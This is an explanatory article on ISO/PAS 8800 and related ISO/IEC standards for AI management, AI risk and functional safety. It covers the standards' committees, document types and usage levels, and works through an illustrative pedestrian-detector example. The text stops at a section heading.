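# ISO/PAS 8800 and the ISO/IEC standards on AI management, AI risk and functional safety

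## What are these standards, and who writes them?

ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's specification for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it in December 2024. It builds on two older vehicle standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also overlaps with a family of general AI standards that ISO writes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. That family includes ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI work; ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management; ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions; and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which follows that report.

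None of these documents is law. A carmaker follows one because it chooses to, or because a customer or a regulator asks for it.

### The two committees

ISO's Technical Committee 22 (TC 22) handles road vehicles, and its Subcommittee 32 (SC 32) handles their electrical and electronic systems. SC 32's scope runs from trailer connectors, fuses and alternators to functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Japan holds its secretariat, and 38 national bodies are participating members. JSAE (2022), Japan's society of automotive engineers, traces TC 22's current structure to a 2015 reorganisation, made partly because of the gap between mature technologies and those growing quickly with advances in electronics and software.

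ISO assigns ISO/PAS 8800 to SC 32's Working Group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence". Other groups in the same subcommittee maintain ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which ISO/PAS 8800 has to fit.

The general AI standards come from Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), the committee through which ISO and IEC do their common work on information technology. SC 42 was proposed in 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute holds the secretariat. SC 42 covers AI as a whole and also has a duty to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

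That duty explains why SC 42 writes for every sector. ISO's list of committees with access to SC 42's documents includes ones for nuclear instrumentation, railways, radiotherapy equipment, lifts and farming data. SC 42 therefore cannot assume a driver, a road or a particular way people could be hurt, as SC 32 can. SC 32 can also assume a safety method that carmakers already know.

The two subcommittees have had a formal liaison since October 2020, and each can read the other's documents. A "horizontal document" creates a stronger link, because other committees must take it into account when they write their own. This definition, from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), is narrower than the common use of "horizontal standard" for any standard meant for every sector. In April 2022, SC 42 approved the forms to propose ISO/IEC 23894 as a horizontal project, and that autumn it did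 the same for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Under the current directives, the management boards of both ISO and IEC must agree before a joint committee's document gains horizontal status.

### The types of document

The letters in a designation show the type of document, which determines whether the text may contain requirements and how many national bodies must approve it. The voting rules below come from the 2026 directives, but ISO/PAS 8800 went to ballot in 2024 under an earlier edition.

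An **International Standard** needs the most agreement. National bodies vote on a draft for twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, the text goes to another vote.

A committee can publish a **Technical Specification** (TS) when a subject is still developing or when it cannot yet agree on a full standard. A TS may contain requirements. It must be approved by two-thirds of the participating members who vote, usually in a single eight-week ballot.

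A **Publicly Available Specification** (PAS) meets an urgent market need. It too may contain requirements, but it needs only a simple majority to be approved. It must not conflict with an existing International Standard, though two competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. ISO tells the public that a PAS represents broader consensus than a Technical Specification (TS), which is hard to reconcile with the voting rules.

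A **Technical Report** (TR) also needs only a simple majority, and it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A company can therefore claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, which has a clause on such claims, but not with ISO/IEC TR 5469.

A PAS can also last at most six years, by which time the committee must convert it into another type of document or ISO withdraws it. That gives ISO/PAS 8800 until about the end of 2030. A record dated 10 February 2026 already lists it at stage 90.92, "to be revised", and an ISO 8800 series is planned to follow. ISO 21448 reached the same stage in October 2025.

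The table lists the main documents. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its policies, roles, processes and reviews, not for particular products.

| Document | Committee | Type | Date | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | TC 22/SC 32 | PAS | December 2024 | A product: AI elements in a vehicle |
| ISO 26262 series | TC 22/SC 32 | International Standard | 2018 (second edition) | A product: electrical and electronic systems that malfunction |
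| ISO 21448 | TC 22/SC 32 | International Standard | June 2022 | A product: functions that fall short without a fault |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | JTC 1/SC 42 | International Standard | 2023 | An organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | JTC 1/SC 42 | International Standard (guidance) | 2023 | A risk process |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | JTC 1/SC 42 | TR | 2024 | A product, for information only: AI in and around safety functions |
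| ISO/IEC 22989 | JTC 1/SC 42 | International Standard | 2022 | Concepts and vocabulary |

### Functional safety and functional insufficiency

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. The general standard for it is IEC 61508, which the ISO 26262 series adapts to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If a short circuit in an airbag controller fires the airbag at motorway speed, that is a random hardware failure. If a programming mistake fires it, the failure is systematic, and every car with that software has the same defect. ISO 26262 covers both kinds of failure. It grades the risk by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and the level determines which requirements apply.

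An automatic emergency brake may rely on a camera and a trained model. If the training images included very few wheelchairs, the model may classify the road as clear when someone crosses it in a wheelchair at dusk. The car then does not brake, even though the camera and chip work and the software runs as its developers wrote it.

This is a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The shortfall can lie in the specification, if nobody said that the brake must respond to wheelchairs, or in the performance of a component that cannot meet the specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) states explicitly that ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of a system, so that standard does not cover this case.

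A machine-learning component can go wrong in both ways. It runs on hardware that fails and inside software that has bugs. Its behaviour also comes from data rather than from rules its developers wrote, so performance shortfalls are harder to find by reading the design.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO sells the full text of its *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), but the free preview includes the complete introduction and table of contents. The account below is based on these and the published scope statement.

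The specification applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It excludes mopeds and one-off systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. It covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of the AI elements. It focuses mainly on machine learning but does not go into detail on any one method, such as deep neural networks.

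If a roadside camera detects objects and sends the results to a car, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the car's interaction with the camera, because a wrong detection can directly affect the car's safety. The specification does not cover the development of the camera's own AI, though the camera's makers can use it as a reference if their field has no guidance of its own.

The specification also has a clause on how far developers can trust the frameworks and tools they use to build an AI model, but it gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI methods. A carmaker that uses an AI system to write its braking code, for example, would have to look elsewhere for guidance on that tool.

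For malfunctions, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. The final text refers only to the series as a whole, but ISO's draft of August 2024 named part 4 on system-level development, part 6 on software and part 8 on supporting processes. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers how to identify "software units" within a neural network. The second annex points to why tailoring is necessary, since a network's learned weights do not divide as neatly as ordinary software into units that a safety engineer can check against a specification.

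For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and adds a causal model that traces an unsafe output back through a chain of errors to classes of root cause. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and to choose measures that reduce the risk. In the wheelchair case, the chain would run from the missed braking to the wrong output and then to the thin training data.

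The extension also applies the idea to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448. That standard covers systems whose safety depends on proper situational awareness, built up from sensors and processing algorithms, such as emergency braking or automated driving. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to the unit's development because the unit does not need to recognise anything on the road, but ISO/PAS 8800 does apply. The unit can still hurt someone if it makes the engine deliver power at the wrong moment.

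The guidance applies to AI in a car only where engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to it, either because the AI performs the function itself or because it serves as a safety mechanism for something else. A system that recommends music would normally be out of scope.

The specification takes its AI-specific definitions from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with a safety-specific definition, in which case the safety definition applies. For example, the two fields use "validation" differently. Machine-learning engineers use validation data to compare candidate models during development, while safety engineers use the term to mean showing that the finished vehicle achieves its safety goals. A team that confused the two meanings could believe it had completed safety validation when it had only compared models.

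### From requirements to operation

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis and risk assessment, the vehicle-level study that identifies hazards, rates their risk and produces the safety goals. ISO leaves that work to ISO 26262 (part 3) and ISO 21448, or to more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. The AI team therefore starts from safety requirements that other people have already allocated to its system. If the vehicle-level study missed a hazard, good work on the AI alone may never reveal it.

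From there the specification sets out a safety life cycle. With the emergency brake as an illustration, it would go roughly as follows:

1. **Requirements.** The team turns the vehicle-level requirement to brake for people into AI safety requirements. It defines the inputs that the model must handle, including lighting, distance and the range of people it may meet. It also selects metrics and sets thresholds for them.
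2. **Design.** The team selects the AI technology and the protective measures around it, such as a redundant second channel or a check for inputs unlike the training data.
3. **Data.** The dataset has a life cycle of its own, from a safety analysis and written requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. This is where someone ought to notice the missing wheelchairs.
4. **Testing and analysis.** Engineers test the AI component, integrate it and test the system again, in simulation and physically. A separate safety analysis concentrates on insufficiencies.
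5. **Operation.** The manufacturer collects field data after the cars go on sale and evaluates the risk that they reveal. If it retrains the model, it has to validate and approve the new version before deploying it.

ISO describes risk reduction as iterative, so the steps do not follow a strict order. After a poor test result, the team may go back to the data or the requirements.

The life cycle centers on the assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI system does not pose unreasonable risk. ISO says the specification depends on this argument because AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. Developers therefore have to make the case for each project.

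For the brake, the top claim might be that the model detects people reliably enough in the conditions where the car will operate. Test results, the dataset analysis and the design of the backup channel would support it. An annex offers an example structure for such an argument, which in the 2024 draft includes places to justify an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The specification also discusses how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning and how to evaluate the finished argument. The manufacturer has to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use, because roads and traffic change even if the model does not.

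This approach suits a field where a fixed test could be outdated within a year or two, but it also relies heavily on judgement. Two carmakers could both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and arrive at different thresholds and evidence for much the same brake, and a weak argument can still follow the expected structure. Much therefore depends on who evaluates the argument and how much they know about both machine learning and vehicle safety.

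## How does ISO/PAS 8800 fit with ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440?

Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this gap, as does ISO/PAS 8800. SC 42's report came out in January 2024, eleven months before ISO/PAS 8800, and is for engineers in any industry who want to use AI in or near a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), and the account below follows that version.

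A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand comes near. TR 5469 grades AI related to such functions in two ways. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how engineers use the AI, and the technology class, from I to III, describes how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology.

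### Usage levels and technology classes

The car uses in this table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Illustrative use in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A perception network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, where it cannot make those decisions | A monitor that looks for faults in the brake's camera |
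| B1 | In development only, for a function that can then decide automatically | An assistant that writes braking code |
| B2 | In development only, with no automated decision-making by the function | A generator of test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A route planner that changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation | An isolated infotainment assistant |

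Some of these placements depend on details. The fault monitor belongs at A2 if it only reports faults, but A1 fits better if it can switch the brake off by itself. TR 5469 also warns that a diagnostic function's grade can change according to whether safety depends on it or it is a minor contributor among many.

The test generator is harder to classify. Levels B1 and B2 differ in whether "the function" can make automated decisions, and an emergency brake can. B2 fits only if the distinction is about whether the AI's own output ends up making decisions on the road. That seems to be the intent, but the wording is ambiguous.

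The infotainment assistant stays at D only while it remains isolated. TR 5469 gives a sandbox or a hypervisor (software that keeps programs on one chip apart) as ways to provide this isolation. If the assistant could slow down the braking software by using up shared memory, it would no longer qualify for D.

The technology class depends on what safety engineers can show. In Class I, they can develop and review the technology under existing standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand would usually qualify. In Class II, existing standards cover part of the job and engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, existing standards do not work and no additional methods fill the gap.

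| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional safety concepts can apply | An appropriate set of requirements for that level | No suitable properties and methods known at publication |
| Level D | Existing functional safety concepts apply | The same | The same |

TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it does not strictly prohibit an A1 use in Class III. SC 42 only recorded that, in January 2024, nobody knew a way to reduce the risk sufficiently. A technique could therefore move from Class III to Class II without changing, if researchers found a good way to verify it.

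The table also limits levels A1 to C to offline learning, which takes place during development, because a model that changes after its tests moves away from the tested behaviour. Only level D can include a system that keeps learning in use. At levels A1 to C, a carmaker could still retrain its braking network, validate the new version and send it to customers, but a car could not adjust its own braking network as it drove. The text on automation is less strict than the table, and calls only for engineers to consider such self-adapting systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

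### How Class II gets its requirements

The Class II column refers to "appropriate" requirements but does not list them, so engineers have to work them out. TR 5469 gives a method for this based on three stages of an AI system: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs.

At each stage, the engineers choose desirable properties, relate them to more specific topics, pick methods that address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the braking network, a desirable property at the data stage might be that the images represent everyone the car could meet. The topic would be rare groups of road users, the method would be to count images by group and lighting, and the criterion would be a minimum count for each combination. At the output stage, the criterion might be a limit on how uncertain the network can be before a backup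 takes over.

An overall argument must then connect these criteria to a general test of acceptable risk, such as whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This argument can be an assurance case, so at this stage the method resembles the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800.

### One network, more than one class

A neural network in a car consists of more than a trained model. TR 5469 lists layers such as the machine-learning framework, compilers, libraries, executable code and chip, and each can belong to a different class.

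The calculations may run on a C++ library, for example. Engineers can review its source code against the software part of IEC 61508, as with any ordinary software, so the library can be Class I. The trained model that uses the library is more likely to be Class II or III, because its behaviour depends on parameters that come from data, and in a large network those parameters are often too complex to understand and check.

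A model that learns from data can still be in Class I. Existing standards can apply if engineers can analyse the learned parameters, verify them and turn them into validated engineering knowledge. This is possible far more often for small models than for image-recognition models.

A supplier that says its detector "was developed to ISO 26262" should therefore be asked which layers it means. The statement might be true of the library and the compiler but be very little evidence of whether the network can recognise a person in a wheelchair.

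### What ISO/PAS 8800 takes over

ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 lists four subjects that the specification takes from ISO/IEC TR 5469 and adapts to road vehicles.

- **Safety-related properties.** TR 5469 discusses automation, explainability, the complexity of the surroundings, resistance to attacks, hardware and the maturity of the technology. Under automation it warns that a human supervisor can add risk. A driver who has not noticed black ice may take over because the automated car seems to be driving too cautiously.
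- **Virtual and physical testing.** Both documents have sections on how simulation and physical tests compare.
- **Confidence in AI development frameworks.** These are the software platforms on which developers build and train models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.
- **Redundancy patterns.** TR 5469 covers ways to detect trouble and switch to another channel, supervisors that hold an AI system within safe limits, and combinations of diverse models.

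ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the usage levels or technology classes. ISO gives no reason. One possible reason is that they would have given carmakers more work without replacing ASIL, the ISO 26262 grade that reflects how dangerous a failure would be. A usage level shows only where the AI is used, so an AI system that controls the windscreen wipers and one that controls the brakes could both be A1.

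ISO/PAS 8800 retains the question behind the technology class. ISO notes that ISO 26262 is enough for some AI technology and that this corresponds to Class I. But ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of the Class III column. A team with a network that nobody knows how to verify would discover the problem only when it tried to complete its assurance argument, and a lenient evaluator might let the argument pass. An explicit class would at least have made the team decide early whether the network could be verified.

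### The problem of level C

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only AI to which engineers can allocate safety requirements. ISO says these uses correspond to levels A1, A2 and C. But TR 5469 defines level C as AI that is not part of a safety function, so it is not obvious why a level C system would have safety requirements.

The different histories of the two fields may explain this. TR 5469 takes its definitions from IEC 61508 and associates functional safety with guards and protective devices. In a chemical plant, one system may run the reactor while another shuts it down if the pressure climbs too high. An AI system that runs the reactor is not part of the shutdown function, but if it lets the pressure climb too high more often, the shutdown system has to act more often. TR 5469 gives this kind of change in the "demand rate" as its example of level C.

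A car's everyday functions are often the ones that can hurt someone. In a plant, the AI-optimised engine controller that ISO uses as an example would look like an ordinary control system, so it would probably be level C. But in a car, engineers following ISO 26262 would put safety requirements on the controller itself, which brings it within ISO/PAS 8800.

This explains a lot, but not everything. The IEC 61508 definition of a safety function includes keeping equipment in a safe state, so a function built into the equipment can count as a safety function, and its AI would then be A1. TR 5469 also names ISO 26262 among the standards from which engineers can take properties, so SC 42 was not writing only for plants.

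Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. An example would be a second pedestrian detector added to a brake that is already safe enough. A carmaker might well call the detector a safety mechanism, which would be another way for Level C to be on ISO's list. But if the detector's failure does not matter much, the main safety requirement it could have is not to interfere with the brake.

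A carmaker should decide whether ISO/PAS 8800 applies by ISO's own test, which is whether engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI. ISO treats the usage levels only as an aid to finding those requirements. For example, the route planner is at level C under TR 5469, but it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 only if engineers assign it a safety requirement in the vehicle-level analysis, perhaps to avoid roads where the automated driving system cannot operate safely.

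### AI as a development tool

Levels B1 and B2 are missing from ISO's list, and here the two documents do differ in coverage. TR 5469 includes the use of AI to design and develop safety functions as one of the three subjects in its scope. ISO/PAS 8800 covers tools for building AI, but not specifically tools that use AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers a bug in the training framework for the braking network. If an AI test generator never produces a scene with a wheelchair, the missing test may matter just as much, but ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific guidance on the generator. The team could turn to TR 5469, but it gives little detail. The table gives the test generator the same Class II entry as the braking network, "appropriate set of requirements", and limits both to offline learning. For a tool, that presumably means it must not keep changing while engineers rely on it.

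### From TR 5469 to TS 22440

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this material into requirements. It began as a single specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which was to combine requirements with guidance. According to ISO's project records, that project was deleted on 6 May 2024. On the same day, the committee registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, for requirements, and Part 2, for guidance. Part 3 contains examples of application.

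All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, a non-AI safety function around an AI system, and AI as a tool. The German standards body, DIN, published the scope of part 1 as *Artificial intelligence*. That scope now includes tools that verify safety functions as well as tools that design and develop them, so the test generator would clearly fit. According to DIN's summary, engineers should use part 1 together with "applicable functional safety standards", so it does not replace IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. *New Work Item Proposal*, the notice for part 2 from the British standards body, BSI, adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

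SC 42 writes the series with the IEC's Subcommittee 65A (SC 65A), which specialises in functional safety. ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives SC 42 the administrative lead. The partnership matters because the two groups work differently. Just before the joint group met in Sydney in October 2025, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, said in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) that people "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wanted AI developers to manage requirements and configurations and to prove that their concept was valid, and said the group was working in this direction. He also mentioned a view that safety functions below Safety Integrity Level 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, do not need strong regulation.

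No available record shows that any part of TS 22440 has been published. The part furthest along on record is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The records for parts 1 and 2 show only their registration in May 2024, so those parts may have progressed since. In August 2026, BSI's catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current.

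### The planned ISO 8800 series

On the vehicle side, WG 14 first planned to divide ISO/PAS 8800 into parts that would remain Publicly Available Specifications. ISO's *New work items* (2026), a list from February, includes a proposal for PAS 8800-1. By 16 March, ISO had abandoned the companion proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. Meanwhile, it had received a new proposal for a full International Standard.

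That project now has two registered parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements and the AI safety life cycle, independent of any technology or application. Later parts could add detailed requirements for machine learning and other methods. The published scopes no longer include the sentence that excludes guidelines for AI-based tools, but they are short, so the omission does not show that the series will cover such tools.

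Serbia's national catalogue dates the registration of both parts to 7 October 2026. October seems right, although national catalogues sometimes swap the day and month, which would make the date 10 July. For TS 22440-3, the same catalogue has separate ISO and IEC records that date the close of comments to 11 and 10 April. If the day and month were swapped, these two dates for the same event would be a month apart.

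WG 14 is also preparing two Technical Reports. DIN lists them as ISO/TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and ISO/TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and gives 2 June 2026 as the start date for both. As Technical Reports, they can show carmakers how to choose a metric but cannot require one.

Another project may or may not belong to this group. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 王 (2026) reported in September that China was leading an international standard on automotive AI safety for the first time, with Chinese and American experts as joint project leaders. Li Bo of China's automotive standards research institute said the standard's main aim was to set quantitative indicators and risk controls, from safety analysis to monitoring on the road. Li gave a failure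 rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

No one can judge that figure without a definition of "incident". A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could have ten incidents a day and still meet the limit. That might be acceptable for brief losses of a backup channel, but not for missed pedestrians.

The article does not give an ISO number or committee. Its emphasis on indicators resembles TR 25026, but it also describes concrete requirements for system architecture, models, hardware and datasets, which a Technical Report could not contain. The project could also be a later part of the ISO 8800 series, but there is not enough evidence to identify it with either.

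### When guidance becomes requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 already contains requirements, and its planned successor would mainly give them wider agreement and a longer life. The move from TR 5469 to TS 22440 is a larger change for SC 42, because a company cannot conform to TR 5469 but could conform to TS 22440-1, and a customer could require that conformity in a contract.

Suppose a supplier sells the same pedestrian detector for cars and for warehouse trucks. Today, its engineers can read TR 5469 as background for both. In a few years, the truck maker might ask for TS 22440-1 alongside IEC 61508, and the carmaker for ISO 8800-2 alongside ISO 26262. The carmaker could also ask for TS 22440-1, since ISO 26262 is itself a functional safety standard. The supplier could reuse its evidence much more easily if the two committees agreed on what counts as part of a safety function.

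The documents are currently not quite consistent, as level C shows. A mismatch in a guidance document takes an engineer some time to resolve, but one between two sets of requirements could mean that the same route planner needs a full safety case for one customer and none for another.

A specification with requirements would also need to state whether engineers may use Class III technology at all and, if so, what evidence would be enough, whereas a Technical Report can record that no adequate method is known. The public scope of TS 22440-1 does not indicate what the joint group will decide.

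ISO/PAS 8800 is due to expire around the end of 2030, so WG 14 has a little over four years from the October registration to complete a replacement.

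## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 add for a carmaker?

ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 cover particular AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company that develops, buys or uses them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives that company advice on managing the risks. BSI's *Information technology* (2023), the British catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001, lists the car industry among the sectors likely to deploy AI.

ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 are now also European Standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) dates the approval of ISO/IEC 23894 to 12 February 2024, and the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), has a European number. Both are therefore listed in national catalogues, but following them is still voluntary.

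### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The account below follows the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which reproduces the ISO/IEC text unchanged.

**Scope.** The company first decides what its management system will cover. It works out its role for each AI system, since a carmaker may develop one, buy another and only use a third. It also identifies what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, and decides whether climate change is a relevant issue. The scope can be a single part of a company, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. A carmaker could include its driver-assistance division and leave out the department that screens job applicants with AI, or do the reverse.

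**Policy and roles.** ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to issue an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and improving its AI management system. Management must also give someone the authority to make sure the system conforms to the standard, and assign someone to report back on how well it performs.

**Risk assessment.** The company sets criteria for the risks it will accept. It then designs an assessment that gives comparable results when repeated. The assessors consider the consequences for the company, individuals and societies, estimate the likelihood where they can, and rank the risks.

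The **impact assessment** covers how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It includes people inside and outside the company but excludes the company's own interests, and its results feed into the risk assessment. A carmaker can use its vehicle safety analysis for the safety part, but it should check that the analysis takes enough account of AI.

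**Treatment.** The company selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It compares them with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one, and adds its own if the list doesn't cover everything it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which names the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a supplier that sells AI but uses none itself might exclude the controls on responsible use. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

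**Audit and improvement.** The company repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Impartial internal auditors check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether it works in practice. Top management reviews the results.

If something does not conform, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same problem exists elsewhere. Suppose engineers find that the training images for an emergency brake include almost no wheelchairs. Adding images would fix the brake, but if the gap broke the company's own data rules, the company would also have to find out why the data review missed it and whether the parking assistant has the same gap.

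### What the annexes contain

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups, including policies, data and suppliers. Most require the company to define or document something but let it choose the content. For example, the control on verification and validation requires measures and criteria for using them, but does not set a maximum error rate.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. Its advice on impact assessment mentions the protection needs of children, elderly people and people with impairments. Companies can adapt this guidance and do not have to justify which parts they follow.

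Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests eleven objectives, including safety, fairness and privacy, and seven sources of risk. One source is an environment so complex that a system's performance becomes uncertain, and the annex gives autonomous driving as its example.

Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001, on using the standard across sectors, explains how to combine it with management standards for information security, privacy and quality. They are fairly easy to combine because ISO gives its management system standards the same clause structure. Annex D lists transport as a relevant sector, but its sector examples come from food and medical devices, and it mentions neither ISO 26262 nor IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard. Its most useful advice for a carmaker is to manage safety for the whole system rather than separately for the AI and everything else, since a pedestrian detector's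 errors, for example, matter because of how they affect braking.

### How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk process but, by design, gives no detailed guidance on running one. Its notes refer companies to ISO/IEC 23894 for that. The account below is based on the free preview of that standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023).

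The document follows the clauses of ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, and adds points about AI where SC 42 thought they were necessary. Elsewhere it refers the reader to ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents. It adds nothing to three of the eight principles in ISO 31000.

The advice on the other five principles varies in its usefulness to a carmaker. One principle is to include stakeholders, who ISO/IEC suggests can help to find situations in which the people in the data are outliers. A wheelchair user, for example, might well think of a street scene that the data team had missed. Another is to use the best available information, and here companies should allow for AI's short history, which limits what they can learn from past experience. The advice also covers contracts, such as who owns training data from a third party and whether a system that keeps learning could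 make a company break a guarantee.

The process runs from setting the context and the risk criteria, through identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, to monitoring and reporting. One annex maps these activities to the life cycle of an AI system.

ISO/IEC 23894 is an International Standard, but it contains guidance rather than requirements. A company can use it to build the risk process that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but an auditor would test that process against ISO/IEC 42001.

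### Two definitions of risk

TR 5469 defines "risk" twice. The functional safety definition, from IEC 61508, is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm here means physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. The organisational definition, from ISO 31000, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.

A lawsuit that costs a carmaker money but doesn't arise from an injury is therefore a risk only in the organisational sense. The possibility that a new detector will work better at night than planned is also an organisational risk, a positive one. For a safety engineer, better detection just lowers the probability of harm.

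The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 treats both definitions of risk as valid for AI, but the rest of the report uses only the functional safety definition. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the organisational definition to "effect of uncertainty". ISO/IEC warns that the different meanings often cause confusion when companies set up a risk process.

A note in ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem by allowing a company to adopt its sector's definition, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to writing about safety in standards. A carmaker could use a harm-based definition for its vehicles and the broader one for the rest of its AI. It would still have to assess consequences for groups and societies, which a study of injuries alone would not fully cover.

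### A pedestrian detector that works worse for some people

Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian detector in a million situations where the car must brake. The figures are invented, and real safety targets are more complicated.

| Group | Situations | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 980,000 | 980 | 0.10% |
| Wheelchair users | 20,000 | 100 | 0.50% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,080 | 0.108% |

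If the safety team has set a limit of 0.12% for everyone together, the detector passes. Yet a wheelchair user is five times as likely to be missed as someone on foot. Wheelchair users make up 2% of the situations but about 9% of the misses. The functional safety definition allows the team to look at each group but does not require it, because probability and severity can be averaged over everybody.

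The ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment is more likely to expose the difference because it requires the company to consider groups. If the safety team then applies the 0.12% limit to each group, the detector fails.

Now suppose engineers improve the detector until it misses 0.02% of people on foot and 0.10% of wheelchair users. Both rates are within the limit, but the fivefold difference remains. Whether the carmaker should do more depends on its fairness objectives, or on whether it accepts such a difference as reasonable in its safety argument.

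| Finding | Does it matter for functional safety? | Does it matter for organisational risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses wheelchair users too often | Yes, the car may hit them | Yes, for safety and fairness |
| Every group is within the limit, but the rates differ | Only if the safety criteria address the difference | Yes, if fairness is an objective |
| A supplier took training photographs without permission | Not directly, though deleting them could weaken the detector | Yes, for privacy and legal duties |
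| Publicity about the difference reduces sales | No | Yes |

Each side can use the other's measurements, but may need to restate them. An engineer can't test "unfair to wheelchair users", so the safety team needs a requirement such as a maximum miss rate for wheelchair users at dusk, at a stated distance, and enough data to check it.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager can accept the remaining risk according to criteria that the company chose. The carmaker cannot use that decision as evidence for ISO/PAS 8800, which, according to ISO, requires a supported claim that there is no unreasonable risk.

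### What products can share

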